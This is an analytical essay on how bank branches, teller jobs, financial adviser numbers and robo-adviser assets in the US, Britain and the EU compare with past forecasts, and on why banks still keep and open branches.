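The official figures show a smaller fall than the Which? count of closures. Britain had 10,410 bank, building society and credit union branches in 2019 and 6,870 in 2024, a drop of 34 percent, according to Office for National Statistics figures reported by Finextra.

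The two sources clearly don't count the same set of branches. If 6,872 closures are 69 percent of the total, Britain had about 10,000 branches at the start of 2015, fewer than the official count four years later, after many had closed. Adding the closures to the official number remaining gives a rough starting total of 13,700 and a fall of about half. This estimate ignores new branches and the gap of up to two years between the figures, so it is only a plausible middle value.

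The US lost 19 percent of its branches on the nearest available dates, just short of Jenkins's range of 20 to 50 percent in ten years. Fewer than a thousand more closures would have put it inside the range. Britain was inside the range after only five years on the official count, and above it on the Which? count. Newspapers that quoted only the 50 percent figure therefore gave their readers a poor forecast for the US and a reasonable one for Britain. The 20 percent figure, which got less attention, was nearly right for the US.

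The EU lies between the two. The European Central Bank counted 122,889 bank offices at the end of 2025, 2.62 percent fewer than a year earlier. That is a loss of about 3,300 offices in one year, compared with about 400 in the US. The number fell in 23 of the 27 member countries, by between 0.2 percent and 12.16 percent. Ten years at the overall EU rate would remove 23 percent of the network, which is also at the low end of Jenkins's range. If closures were faster in earlier years, the ten-year loss would be higher.

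Customers in Britain probably noticed branch closures more than those in the US did. In a survey of its members, Which? found that 40 percent had lost their local branch in the previous five years. Which? members are not a cross-section of the public, but a US survey would be unlikely to find a similar share, because the average distance to a branch there grew by a quarter of a mile at most.

Technology alone does not easily explain these differences. Americans and Britons had the same phones and much the same banking apps, yet Britain closed a far larger share of its branches.

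### Total bank staff

Citi's forecasts for all bank staff implied that the US and Europe together would lose more than 1.8 million jobs by 2025, as City A.M. reported at the time.

EU banks employed 2.13 million people at the end of 2025, according to an ECB figure reported in SigmaLive's *Cyprus banks cut 4,634 jobs and close 370 branches in ten years* (2026). That is 26 percent below Citi's starting total of 2.89 million. But the ECB figure excludes Britain, which has since left the EU, and Citi's total very probably included it. If so, the real fall was smaller, because part of the 26 percent comes from no longer counting British bank staff. Citi's forecast was wrong either way, because the EU without Britain still had 330,000 more bank workers than the 1.8 million Citi expected in all of Europe.

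EU banks have also been cutting offices faster than staff. In 2025 the number of offices fell by 2.62 percent and the number of staff by 0.80 percent, and staff numbers did not fall in 11 of the 27 countries. Closing a branch does not eliminate the jobs of the bank's lawyers, programmers or compliance officers.

Citi's forecast, which meant a loss of about 770,000 jobs in the US alone, was probably much too high. If each of the 18,000 closed branches employed ten people, including tellers, which is a generous assumption, the closures removed 180,000 jobs. About 80,000 more teller jobs disappeared from branches that stayed open, bringing the total to about 260,000, a third of the forecast. The other half a million would have had to come from head offices, call centers, mortgage lenders and processing work. Citi's analysts did think that software could eventually take over the processing, but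 a loss of that size would have been several times larger than the fall in tellers, which was already the most visible decline in the industry.

Citi's analysts correctly predicted that the decline in teller jobs would accelerate and that robo-advice would complement advisers more than replace them. They were wrong to expect the decline in teller jobs to extend to the whole bank.

### Advisers, and a drop that probably did not happen

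The official count of adviser jobs was 271,900 in 2016, 326,000 in 2024 and 299,400 in 2025. Taken at face value, these figures show that the occupation grew by a fifth in eight years and then lost 8 percent of its jobs in one year.

If that loss were real, it might be the first sign of the displacement that people expected a decade earlier, arriving just as language models became good at conversation. There are reasons to doubt it, however, because the FRED series of full-time advisers rose over the same year, and so did median pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave a median of $102,140 for May 2024, which rose to $105,070 a year later. That increase of 2.9 percent nearly matched the 3.0 percent for all workers, whereas one would expect slower growth if firms were shedding advisers. But pay at the 10th percentile hardly moved, from $49,990 to $50,190, so demand for beginners may have weakened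 a little.

The make-up of the two totals gives a clue to where the fall came from. Banks and other lenders employed about 48,900 advisers in 2024 (15 percent of the total) and about 47,900 in 2025 (16 percent), which is no real change. In 2024 the four largest groups of employers had about 264,000 advisers, or 81 percent of the total, and the remaining 62,000 were self-employed or worked in other industries. The May 2025 employer survey, which leaves out the self-employed, found 266,800 advisers, only about 33,000 fewer than the official total for the year.

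These numbers fit together well if payroll jobs held roughly steady and the estimate of self-employed advisers, which comes from the noisier household survey, shrank. Most of the drop therefore looks like a change in the estimate. This is an inference from rounded shares, not an official explanation, so a modest real fall remains possible.

From 2016 to 2025, the official count rose by 10 percent, the household survey by 12 percent and the FRED series by 11 percent. The three series differ widely in the years between, but their similar growth over the whole period makes an increase of about a tenth the best estimate. It also suggests that the 2024 official figure was too high rather than the 2025 figure too low.

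The number of advisers grew by a tenth in nine years, or about 1.1 percent a year. Official projections from the mid-2010s implied growth of 2.4 to 2.7 percent a year, so they correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its speed. In 2025 they would have looked almost exactly right, because the 2024 count implied growth of 2.3 percent a year.

### How the adviser projection fell from 17 percent to 1 percent

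The official outlook for advisers has changed more than the number of advisers. The Bureau projected ten-year growth of 17 percent starting from 2023, 10 percent starting from 2024, and 1 percent starting from 2025.

The Bureau based its 10 percent projection on an ageing population and on the replacement of company pensions by individual retirement accounts, which leave people to manage their own savings. It thought robo-advisers might temper demand, but only a little, because people would still go to human advisers for complicated questions. In the following edition it wrote that AI tools may moderate demand. Baby boomers kept retiring between the two editions, so the change in outlook has more to do with technology, or with the lower starting count, than with demography.

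A rise of 1 percent from 299,400 gives about 302,000 advisers in 2035, about 55,000 fewer than the 357,200 previously projected for 2034. About 27,000 of that gap comes from the lower starting figure, which is probably a matter of estimation. The other 28,000 comes from slower expected growth, which is a real change in the forecast. The projection for all occupations was 3 percent in both editions, so projected growth for advisers went from much faster than average to slower than average.

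The new projection may not deserve much weight. The same agency underestimated the loss of teller jobs by a factor of four and overestimated adviser growth over the same period. Its adviser projection has also moved by 16 percentage points in two editions, which is mainly evidence that nobody knows how the occupation will change. Neither the 17 percent figure nor the 1 percent figure proves whether advisers are safe from AI.

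### Robo-adviser assets

US robo-advisers managed roughly $230 billion in 2020, a little over a tenth of the $2.2 trillion A.T. Kearney had forecast. Their assets had still grown by about 65 percent a year from Cerulli's starting figure.

The smaller forecasts came closer. Cerulli's forecast of $489 billion was about twice the outcome. MyPrivateBanking forecast $255 billion for the whole world. If the US still had about 83 percent of the market, as it did in 2014, the world total was about $277 billion and the forecast was only slightly low. MyPrivateBanking's forecast also got the least attention of the group.

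These scores depend on whether the total includes hybrid advice, in which software manages the portfolio and a person talks with the client. A.T. Kearney's survey question excluded hybrid services, while Cerulli's forecast relied on them. Leaving them out of the total therefore makes Cerulli look worse than it deserves, and including them makes A.T. Kearney look better than it deserves. If a client moves $300,000 to a hybrid service and speaks to its adviser twice a year, Cerulli would count this as a success for robo-advice, even though the client still has a human adviser.

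Citi's scenarios ran to 2025, so 2020 is a halfway check. Starting from $14 billion in 2015, growth of 50 percent a year gives $106 billion in 2020, growth of 75 percent gives $230 billion, and doubling every year gives $448 billion. The middle scenario was almost exactly right for 2020, though partly by luck, since the starting figure seems to have been a worldwide estimate.

Staying on target was much harder. To reach even the lowest scenario for 2025, $0.8 trillion, robo-advisers needed to grow by about 28 percent a year after 2020. The middle scenario of $3.8 trillion required another five years of 75 percent growth, adding about $1.6 trillion in the last year alone. The highest, $14.3 trillion, required growth of almost 130 percent a year, about twice what the industry had managed when it was small. The main weakness of all the scenarios is that early growth rates from a tiny base are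 a bad guide to later ones.

A.T. Kearney expected half of the $2.2 trillion to come out of existing investments. A 1 percent fee on that half is $11 billion a year, near the top of the firm's forecast that advisers would lose $8 billion to $12 billion in revenue. The same calculation for the $230 billion that arrived gives $1.15 billion a year, or about $4,200 for each adviser counted in 2016. This calculation assumes that all the money drawn from existing investments had belonged to clients who paid an adviser 1 percent. Most of the likely early adopters in A.T. Kearney's survey had no adviser, so the true loss was probably a good deal smaller.

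## How cash machines and then phones changed the demand for tellers

The number of teller jobs equals the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers in each:

teller jobs = branches × tellers per branch.

Total teller jobs equal the number of branches times the average number of tellers per branch. This is true by definition and doesn't explain on its own why jobs rise or fall, but it separates how many branches banks run from how many tellers they put in each. A machine that takes over counter work lets a bank put fewer tellers in each branch. Total teller jobs then depend on whether banks open or close branches. US banks were opening branches when cash machines spread and closing them when banking apps spread.

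### Bessen's account of the cash machine

The best-known account of cash machines and jobs is the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Banks first installed the machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Because each branch became cheaper to run, banks seeking a larger market share opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other products.

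In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the essayist David Oks (2026) reports that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, and that the US went from 31 machines per million people in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000. Customers were slow to switch. When Citibank spent $50 million on machines in 1977, the New York Times reported that most customers at a branch in Queens still preferred to wait for a teller.

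Bessen's two figures, however, do not produce a rise in teller jobs:

13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93.

That is 7 percent fewer urban tellers in 2004 than in 1988. In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen put the starting number at 21 tellers per branch, which makes the fall between 11 and 12 percent. Starting from 20, banks would have had to open 54 percent more branches to keep the number of tellers level. A 7 percent fall over sixteen years is small and supports Bessen's broader point that a machine can take over an occupation's most common task without eliminating the occupation, but not the stronger statement in the same remarks that "the labor-saving technology actually created more jobs".

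Bessen's figure of 13 tellers per urban branch also cannot describe a typical US branch. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine* reports about 600,000 tellers nationally in 2010, when the country had close to 99,500 bank branches. That is about six tellers per branch, or fewer if credit unions are included. Bessen's urban branches must have been much larger than average, so the percentage changes are a safer guide than the teller counts.

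### Why the national total rose anyway

The same Michigan page gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, so the number roughly doubled in forty years. In a footnote to *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) explains that bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, fell through the 1990s during the savings and loan crisis (a wave of failures among small mortgage lenders), then began growing again. The early surge came before banks had installed most of their cash machines, so the machines cannot have caused much of it.

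Changes in the law caused some of the growth in branches. For much of the twentieth century, many states limited how many branches a bank could open, and banks mostly could not branch across state lines. States relaxed their limits from the 1970s onwards, and a 1994 federal act opened the way to interstate branching from 1997. Bessen names deregulation as one reason for the growth, alongside marketing, as does the economist David Autor, whom Oks quotes.

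Neither economist says how much of the 43 percent came from deregulation and how much from cheaper branches, and the answer matters a great deal. Suppose the two contributed equally, each raising the number of urban branches by about 20 percent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Then cash machines on their own would have changed the number of urban tellers by a factor of

0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78,

a fall of 22 percent. In that case the machines did displace tellers, and a legal change that happened at about the same time hid most of the loss. The equal split is only an illustration, but any contribution from deregulation makes the cash machine look worse for tellers than it does in the usual story.

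Bessen's urban figures leave out tellers in small towns, whose numbers may have changed differently. A count of people can also rise when banks replace full-time tellers with part-time ones, but this can't explain the growth after 2000. Bessen measured that growth in full-time equivalents, which count two half-time tellers as one, and it averaged 2.0 percent a year.

### What the phone removed

A customer with a cheque still had to take it to a teller or a machine, and the machine was often in the wall of the branch. Phones removed the need for that trip by letting the customer photograph the cheque and send the picture to the bank through an app. The Check 21 Act, a federal law of 2003, let banks process an image of a cheque instead of moving the paper around the country, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits it with helping to make phone deposits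 possible.

Naz Koont's *The Digital Banking Revolution* (2024) reproduces a survey that asked bank customers which features of their mobile app they valued most. Checking balances came first, with 73 percent, followed by depositing a cheque with the phone's camera, with 52 percent. Only 12 percent chose opening an account and 10 percent chose applying for a loan. The popular features replaced tellers' work at the counter, while the unpopular ones would have replaced work that other branch staff do at a desk.

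Bank customers also visited branches less often as mobile banking grew. The research firm Javelin found that the share who went every week fell from 40 percent to 28 percent, according to Financial Planning's *For Millions, Mobile Banking Now Trumps Going to a Branch, Study Finds*.

When customers visit less often, queues shorten and each branch needs fewer tellers, as happened after the cash machine arrived. But a branch that people rarely visit also wins the bank fewer new customers, so the bank has less reason to open another and more reason to close one of two nearby branches. The cash machine made branches cheaper to run while customers still wanted them. Mobile banking made many customers want them less, and lower staff costs do not bring that demand back.

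### How the loss since 2016 divides

The official count of teller jobs fell from 502,700 in 2016 to 339,200 in 2025, or 67.5 percent of the 2016 level. Dividing that loss between branch closures and fewer tellers per branch requires branch totals for the same two years. Adding about 20,000 credit union branches to Federal Reserve figures gives about 114,700 branches in 2014 and 96,700 in 2024. If the total fell at a steady rate, it was about 110,900 in 2016. Subtracting the net loss of about 400 bank branches in 2025 from the 2024 total leaves about 96,300.

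Tellers per branch therefore fell from about 4.5 to 3.5, and the two factors multiply to the total:

0.869 × 0.777 = 0.675.

Because the factors multiply, the loss can be divided between them using logarithms. Branch closures account for ln 0.869 ÷ ln 0.675, or about 36 percent of the loss, and thinner staffing accounts for the other 64 percent. Closures were probably slower in 2014 and 2015 than later, which would mean there were more branches in 2016 than the number used here, and a larger share for closures. But there were almost certainly no more branches in 2016 than in 2014, and using the 2014 number gives 44 percent, so closures explain less than half of the loss either way.

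| | Branches | Tellers per branch | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban branches, 1988 to 2004 | +43% (+2.3% a year) | −35% (−2.7% a year) | −7% (−0.5% a year) |
| All bank and credit union branches, 2016 to 2025 | −13% (−1.5% a year) | −22% (−2.8% a year) | −33% (−4.3% a year) |

Tellers per branch fell at almost the same yearly rate in both periods, with no sharp break when phones replaced cash machines as the new technology. The data cover different sets of branches, so the close match may be partly coincidence. The number of branches changed much more, from growing by 2.3 percent a year to shrinking by 1.5 percent. If banks had kept all their 2016 branches and cut tellers per branch as they did, about 391,000 teller jobs would have remained in 2025, about 51,000 more than there were.

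### Studies of mobile banking and branches

The number of branches fell as phones spread, but that does not prove phones caused the decline. Three groups of researchers have tried to isolate the effect of phones by finding places or banks that got mobile banking earlier for reasons unrelated to banking.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, used the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for convenient banking by phone, to estimate how mobile banking affected bank branches. Coverage rose from 4 percent of the US population in 2007 to 86 percent in 2018. They compared branch numbers in counties of the same state that gained coverage at different speeds. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the number of branches by 1.4 percent. The national number fell by 9 percent over the period, so on this estimate 3G accounts for about a sixth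 of the fall. The effect was more than twice as large in counties with younger populations, and banks that already had few branches relative to their deposits cut their networks by 4 percent.

Phone companies may have built networks first in rich areas, where banks also wanted branches, which would hide part of the effect. So Jiang and colleagues made a second estimate using lightning, which damages equipment and slows network building. This gave a 27.6 percent fall in branches, three times the whole national decline. That is hard to accept as a national average, because counties with a lot of lightning ended up only about 3.5 percent behind in coverage, and the method divides the difference in branches by that small gap. This multiplies any difference between stormy and calm counties by almost 30, whether or not phones caused it. The researchers found no link between lightning and branches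 in the years before 3G. They suggest that remote, stormy places may have responded more strongly. The version published in the Journal of Finance, *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026), also concludes that 3G reduced branch networks, especially in younger counties.

Charlotte Haendler (2023), in *Essays in Banking and Consumer Finance*, studied small community banks, those with less than $1 billion in assets, from 2010 to 2019. Haendler measured improvements in mobile service by the amount of radio spectrum the government newly licensed to phone companies in each county. An extra 100 megahertz, which many counties gained between 2015 and 2017, raised the chance that a county's small banks would have a net loss of branches the following year from about 15 percent to 21 percent. The chance of a net gain fell from 9 percent to under 5. Small banks were slow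 to launch apps, and their depositors moved to larger banks that had them.

These numbers overstate the effect on buildings and staff. Haendler notes that larger banks acquired 60 to 80 percent of the small-bank branches that disappeared each year, and the rest closed permanently. If the same proportions apply to the extra losses, better mobile service raised the chance of a permanent closure by only one or two percentage points. Tellers in acquired branches may have kept working there for the new owner.

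Koont studied how mobile apps affected individual banks rather than places. AT&T was the iPhone's only US carrier in its first years, so banks whose customers lived where AT&T's signal was strong had more reason to launch an app early than banks in Verizon's territory. Banks that launched an app cut their branches by roughly 6 percent in each county where they operated, but did not leave counties altogether. The margin of error on that estimate runs from about zero to 12 percent. In the earlier paper of the same title, Koont (2023) also compared a model of the US banking system with a version without digital banking. In the model, digital banking led the average bank to close 5.8 percent of its branches.

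Excluding the lightning estimate, mobile banking seems to have reduced branch numbers by between 1 and 6 percent before the pandemic, less than the national fall. There are two reasons to think the true effect is larger. All three studies compare more exposed places or banks with less exposed ones, so they miss any effect phones had everywhere at once. If a national bank closed branches in every state because its customers had the app, the comparison would not capture much of that effect. The data also stop in 2018 or 2019, just before the pandemic's wave of closures.

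The bigger gap is that these estimates cover branches but not tellers per branch, and the decline in tellers per branch accounts for most of the job losses since 2016. The evidence that phones caused that decline is therefore indirect, resting on the fall in visits and the overlap between what apps do and what tellers did.

### The crisis, mergers and interest rates

The 2008 financial crisis doesn't seem to fully explain the loss of teller jobs, although the number of branches peaked shortly after it and banks that had overbuilt in the boom had good reason to close branches. Oks points out that teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007 and kept falling after the banks had recovered. The crisis also doesn't explain why the losses sped up after 2016.

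Mergers are a better explanation for closures. When two banks with branches on the same street combine, one branch becomes redundant regardless of phone banking. *Nonparametric Identification of Spatial Treatment Effect Boundaries* (2025) documents that closures between 2010 and 2023 were concentrated in wealthy urban areas where branches overlapped. These areas also have many customers who bank by phone, so the pattern fits either cause. Mergers don't explain staffing well. If a bank closes one of two neighbouring branches and its customers move to the other, the remaining branch should need more tellers, but the average number of tellers per branch fell by more than a fifth.

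Low interest rates make deposits less valuable, which may also have led banks to close branches. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, studied openings and closings from 2001 to 2023 and concluded that both depended mainly on the value of a branch's deposits. Banks closed branches where customers were quick to move their money for a better rate, which makes a branch less profitable. Those customers were also more likely to bank online, and the researchers do not treat phones as a separate cause. In their account, the pandemic sped up closures by making people rely more on digital banking.

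This explanation fits the recent history of branches well. Closures surged in 2020, when the central bank's rate returned to near zero, and the number of branches fell more slowly after rates rose. It does less to explain the 22 percent fall in tellers per branch, which happened over a period that included both high and low rates. Low rates can make a bank want to save on wages, but it can only do so if customers need the counter less.

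### Oks's argument, and how well it holds

The story of the cash machine is still popular. J.D. Vance, the US vice president, told an interviewer that the country has more tellers than when the machine was created. Adam Schickling (2026), Vanguard's chief economist, opened an August column on AI and jobs in *Vanguard Chief Economist* with the same story.

Oks accepts Bessen's account of the cash machine but thinks it is incomplete. Oks argues that the machine automated tasks within an existing "paradigm", the branch, where there was always other work for people to do. The iPhone created a different way of banking that did not require those tasks. Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs much more often when a technology replaces the setting of their work than when it takes over tasks within that setting. Oks's evidence is mostly timing. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000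 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

Vance's claim, which Oks calls wrong, depends on which count of tellers is used. The official total of 339,200 for 2025 is above the Michigan figure of just under 300,000 for 1970, but the household survey's 224,000 is well below it. If the 1970 number came from a census of households, as seems likely, the household survey is the fairer comparison and Oks is right.

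Bessen's 2016 paper followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen treated self-service separately from automation, since an airline kiosk moves work from the agent to the traveller. Photographing a cheque at home likewise moves work from the teller to the customer, so the paper did not set out to measure one of the changes that hurt tellers most.

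Oks's emphasis on the iPhone is harder to defend. In the survey data that Jiang and colleagues use, only 6 percent of households used mobile banking as their main way to access their accounts in 2013, while 35 percent used a computer. By then full-time teller jobs were already in steep decline. Between 2013 and 2019 the share relying mainly on phones rose by 29 percentage points, while the share relying on computers fell by 12 and on branches by 11, so at least as many users switched to phones from computers as from branches. Phones made online banking more convenient and added cheque deposit, but customers had already started moving away from the counter. Counting only full-time jobs also exaggerates the decline if banks moved tellers to part-time hours. Citi's analysts counted all tellers and found a fall of only 15 percent between 2007 and the mid-2010s.

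The split between the two factors is also a problem for Oks. If the phone had done away with the setting of the job, most tellers who lost their jobs should have lost them because their branches closed. Instead, most of the job losses since 2016 happened in branches that stayed open but had less work for tellers, and two-thirds of households still used a teller at least occasionally in 2023. The argument fits the evidence much better if the relevant setting was the visit and not the building. That version is also closer to an ordinary claim about demand, that cash machines did not threaten tellers' jobs as long as customers kept coming to branches.

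### The tellers who remain

Katherine Townsend Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an analysis for the Burning Glass Institute, that job postings for tellers fell by almost two-thirds between 2010 and 2024, while employment fell by nearly 30 percent. The official count fell by more than that after 2016 alone, so her employment figure probably comes from a different series. One would expect postings to fall faster than jobs when an occupation shrinks without many layoffs. A bank with 100 tellers that loses 20 a year has to advertise 20 posts to keep the same number. If it decides to shrink by 5 a year, it advertises 15, so in the first year postings drop by a quarter and jobs by only 5 percent.

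Banks have meanwhile created two jobs that overlap with the teller's, the universal banker and the relationship banker. They may still serve customers at the counter, but banks expect them to understand loans, help people with the app and sell products. Bessen described tellers moving into this kind of work, but the job title often changes too. Some of the fall in teller numbers must therefore be relabelling, since a former teller who still cashes cheques but also handles loan enquiries may no longer count as one. Kiernan does not estimate how many tellers have moved into these jobs.

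The new jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s, and the median is now about $52,000. That is still more than a teller earns, but the drop does not easily fit the idea that automating cash work made the remaining human skills more valuable. Perhaps banks first gave the title to experienced staff and later to almost everyone in the branch.

Moving up from a teller job is also difficult. Kiernan finds that 64 percent of tellers are promoted within three years, but many of them only become senior tellers, and just 4 percent move into better-paid jobs such as loan officer. Most occupations that tellers commonly move into typically require a degree, which 83 percent of tellers do not have.

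## What a branch is still for

Banks have cut tellers much faster than branches, and in 2026 they opened slightly more branches than they closed. Although little work is left at the counter, banks keep branches mainly because they bring in cheap deposits. Banks also use them to open accounts, lend to small businesses, sort out problems and sell investment advice.

### What a branch earns from deposits

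A branch earns most of its income from the spread on deposits. Because a bank could otherwise borrow at close to the central bank's policy rate, the yearly gain from a branch is roughly

deposits × (policy rate − rate paid to depositors) − running cost.

The policy rate can change a lot within a few years. The Federal Reserve paid banks 0.10 percent interest on the money they kept with it in early 2021 and 5.40 percent in early 2024.

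Banks rarely publish the running cost of a single branch, but their hiring plans allow a rough estimate. In 2024 Chase, the consumer arm of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to open more than 500 branches and hire 3,500 people over three years, or about seven for each new branch (Chase, 2026). At $52,000 each, the median pay for relationship bankers, seven employees cost $364,000 a year. Benefits, rent, security and equipment might bring the total to $1 million. The example below also assumes that the branch holds $60 million in deposits and pays depositors a quarter of the policy rate.

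| | Policy rate of 0.10% | Policy rate of 5.40% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate paid to depositors | 0.025% | 1.35% |
| Spread | 0.075% | 4.05% |
| Saving on $60 million | $45,000 | $2,430,000 |
| Running cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Yearly gain or loss | −$955,000 | +$1,430,000 |

The same branch loses almost $1 million a year at the low rate and earns $1.4 million at the high one. It breaks even at a policy rate of about 2.2 percent. The cost figure is a rough guess, but the branch would make money at the high rate even if it cost twice as much to run.

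In practice a bank's income moves more slowly than this, because many of its loans and investments have fixed rates for years. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update Transcript* (2026), the chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, expected the rate paid by the Federal Reserve to average 0.83 percentage points less in 2026 than in 2025, costing the whole firm about $2 billion. That is about 2 percent of the $95 billion in net interest income the firm forecast outside its trading business. The same drop would cut the saving on deposits in the example by 15 percent. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the firm's total includes interest on credit cards.

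Higher rates also tempt customers to move their money elsewhere. Barnum said this had reduced Chase's retail balances after the Federal Reserve began raising rates. The branch in the example would still make about $820,000 a year at the high rate if it lost a quarter of its deposits, so the wider spread more than makes up for the loss.

When a bank closes a branch, it doesn't lose all of that branch's deposits. If the bank has another branch two streets away, most customers will probably stay, and the bank saves $1 million by closing one. At the high rate, closing the example branch pays only if less than about 41 percent of its deposits would leave. But in a city where the bank has no branches, nearly every deposit at a new branch is new to the bank. A bank can therefore sensibly close branches in one place while opening them in another, even with the same technology and interest rates.

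Citizens, a regional bank, is doing something similar within its own territory. It plans to close most of its supermarket branches and replace about half of them with standalone branches nearby (Kline, 2026, *Citizens to exit in-store branches, build standalones nearby*). Its executives think the change could attract $20 billion to $30 billion in low-cost deposits over several years. If they are right, the type of branch matters as well as its distance from customers.

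### What customers still come in for

In *Bank Branch Access*, Sakong and Zentefis (2024) studied branch visits using mobile phone location data from 2018 and 2019. Their data covered 51,369 branches, about 60 percent of the US total, and they counted a phone as a visitor if it stayed at least four minutes. Excluding the top and bottom tenth of branches, the median stay at a branch ranged from about six minutes to two and a half hours. Sakong and Zentefis think this range reflects a mix of quick errands, such as depositing cash, and long ones, such as arranging a loan. Staff phones might also explain some of the longest stays.

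Mobile banking had not replaced branch visits by 2019. In a government survey that year, cited by Sakong and Zentefis, 81 percent of households that relied mainly on mobile banking had visited a branch in the past year, the same share as for all households. About one in five of the mobile users had gone at least ten times. In a Deloitte survey of 17,000 bank customers the same year, most, across generations, preferred to open an account at a branch. These surveys predate the pandemic, which pushed many people towards digital banking, so the shares are probably lower now.

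Small businesses use branches much more than households do. Sakong and Zentefis cite a 2018 Mercator Advisory Group survey in which 79 percent of small business owners visited a branch at least once a week and 24 percent went every day. Many have cash to deposit. Some also need loans, and a small firm can be hard to judge from its paperwork alone, so it helps if staff know the owner and the area.

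Nguyen (2019), whom Adams and Sherlund cite, found that small-business lending fell after banks closed branches because of mergers. Banks often close branches where business is already declining, and lending would fall there anyway. A merger can make a branch redundant in a healthy area too, so a fall in lending is easier to attribute to the closure. The fall also suggests that other lenders, including online ones, did not fully replace the lost loans. Adams and Sherlund add that the average distance between small firms and their lenders has grown mainly because card lenders have gained market share. Individual banks still lend at about the same distances as before, and credit cards are a poor substitute for bank loans when a firm needs to buy something like a delivery van.

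Customers also go to a branch when something has gone wrong, such as a blocked account or a payment they don't recognise. Axios' *JPMorgan Chase to open 160 new bank branches in 2026* (2026) cites an Accenture survey in which 64 percent of customers relied on branches to resolve disputes that they couldn't settle online. The figure doesn't show how common such disputes are. Chase has also held more than 2,250 workshops on avoiding scams since January 2025 (Randall, *Wall Street bank to double community banking staff*, 2026), but that count doesn't show how many scams the workshops prevented. The evidence that branches help prevent fraud is much thinner than the evidence on deposits.

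Selling investment advice may be the branch function that has grown most. Marianne Lake, who then ran JPMorgan's US consumer business, wrote that branch referrals bring in 90 percent of first-time investors at its wealth management arm (Lake (2026), in *Letter to Shareholders*). The arm had 159,000 first-time investors in 2025, so about 143,000 came through a branch. More than 5 million affluent households bank with Chase but only 21 percent invest with it, which leaves many more to refer. The bank added about 300 advisers in 2025, for a total of more than 6,000. A teller who notices a large balance can introduce the customer to an adviser in the same branch, while a robo-adviser has to pay for advertising to reach that customer.

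Finally, a branch advertises the bank. Sakong and Zentefis report that in the Federal Reserve's 2019 survey of household finances, 43 percent of respondents said the location of branches was their main reason for choosing where to keep their main current account. That share has stayed between 43 and 49 percent since 1989, even as online and mobile banking arrived, so some customers must be choosing a bank for a branch they seldom enter.

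### JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America

Chase had 5,083 branches in 2025, 6.1 percent more than in 2021. It has opened over 1,000 since 2018, which Lake says is more than all its large competitors combined. In February 2026 it said it would open more than 160 branches that year in over 30 states and renovate nearly 600. The main targets were the Carolinas, Florida, Pennsylvania, Kansas, Massachusetts and Tennessee.

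By the end of July, Chase had opened 77 of the 160 branches it planned for the year, about 11 a month (Chase, 2026). It described itself as on track, but it would need to open almost 17 a month for the rest of the year to reach its target. The July openings included Foley in Alabama, Columbus in Mississippi and Cold Spring in Kentucky, which are unlikely places for a showcase. The firm is also building a more expensive kind of branch for clients with $1 million to $5 million to invest, and in August it opened one above an ordinary branch on Chicago's main shopping street.

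The bank's stated reason is deposits. Lake put its share of US retail deposits at 11.1 percent, up two percentage points from 2019, and its goal at 15 percent. New branches make up only about a fifth of the network but contributed about 40 percent of the gain, or roughly 0.8 points. Jennifer Roberts, who runs Chase's consumer bank, told the Financial Times that new branches should become profitable within four years and were doing so months early, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants to Open 160 Branches in 2026*.

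JPMorgan's own figures don't show what would have happened without the branches. Chase might have won some of the same customers through its app and advertising. JPMorgan has also said that its deposit share is highest where it has the most branches, but a bank tends to build most where it is already popular. Chase has about 7 percent of the country's bank offices and 11 percent of retail deposits, which is at least consistent with a link between the two.

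Some of the new branches also serve other purposes. Chase runs 19 "Community Centers", mostly in poorer areas, which offer free classes on budgeting and credit, and it plans to double the number. ABC News' *JPMorgan Chase plans to expand Community Center program* (2026) notes that federal law requires banks to serve low-income communities, and that these branches tend to open more accounts than others nearby. JPMorgan reports that personal savings balances at the first center, in Harlem, grew 73 percent in five years. But those years included the pandemic, when government payments raised bank balances across the country, so the figure means little without a comparison.

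Bank of America has moved more slowly. In 2023 it promised to open a first branch in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2024 and five in the state by the end of 2026. *Despite three years, still no branch* (Everett, 2026) reports that none had opened by November 2026, when the bank was planning ten in Birmingham and Huntsville from early 2027. But it opened its first branches in Wisconsin in October, and it plans eight around New Orleans in the second half of 2027.

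Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that clients who are buying a home, starting a business or planning for retirement "want to sit down with someone they trust". More than 95 percent of the bank's dealings with clients are digital, yet customers booked about 10 million appointments with its specialists in a year, an average of about eleven per working day at each of its roughly 3,500 branches. That would keep a few specialists busy but would not require a long counter. The bank is also opening branches in new cities after years of closing them elsewhere.

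### Are large banks just taking customers from smaller ones?

One could explain the whole revival as a few rich banks competing for a fixed pool of deposits. Chase measures its success by its share of deposits, and every point it gains comes from another bank or credit union. A new branch can be profitable for Chase even if customers don't want more branches overall. Other banks were still closing branches in 2025. Axios reports that banks closed 264 branches in the first half of that year, including net closures of 44 at Flagstar, 36 at U.S. Bancorp and 35 at TD Bank.

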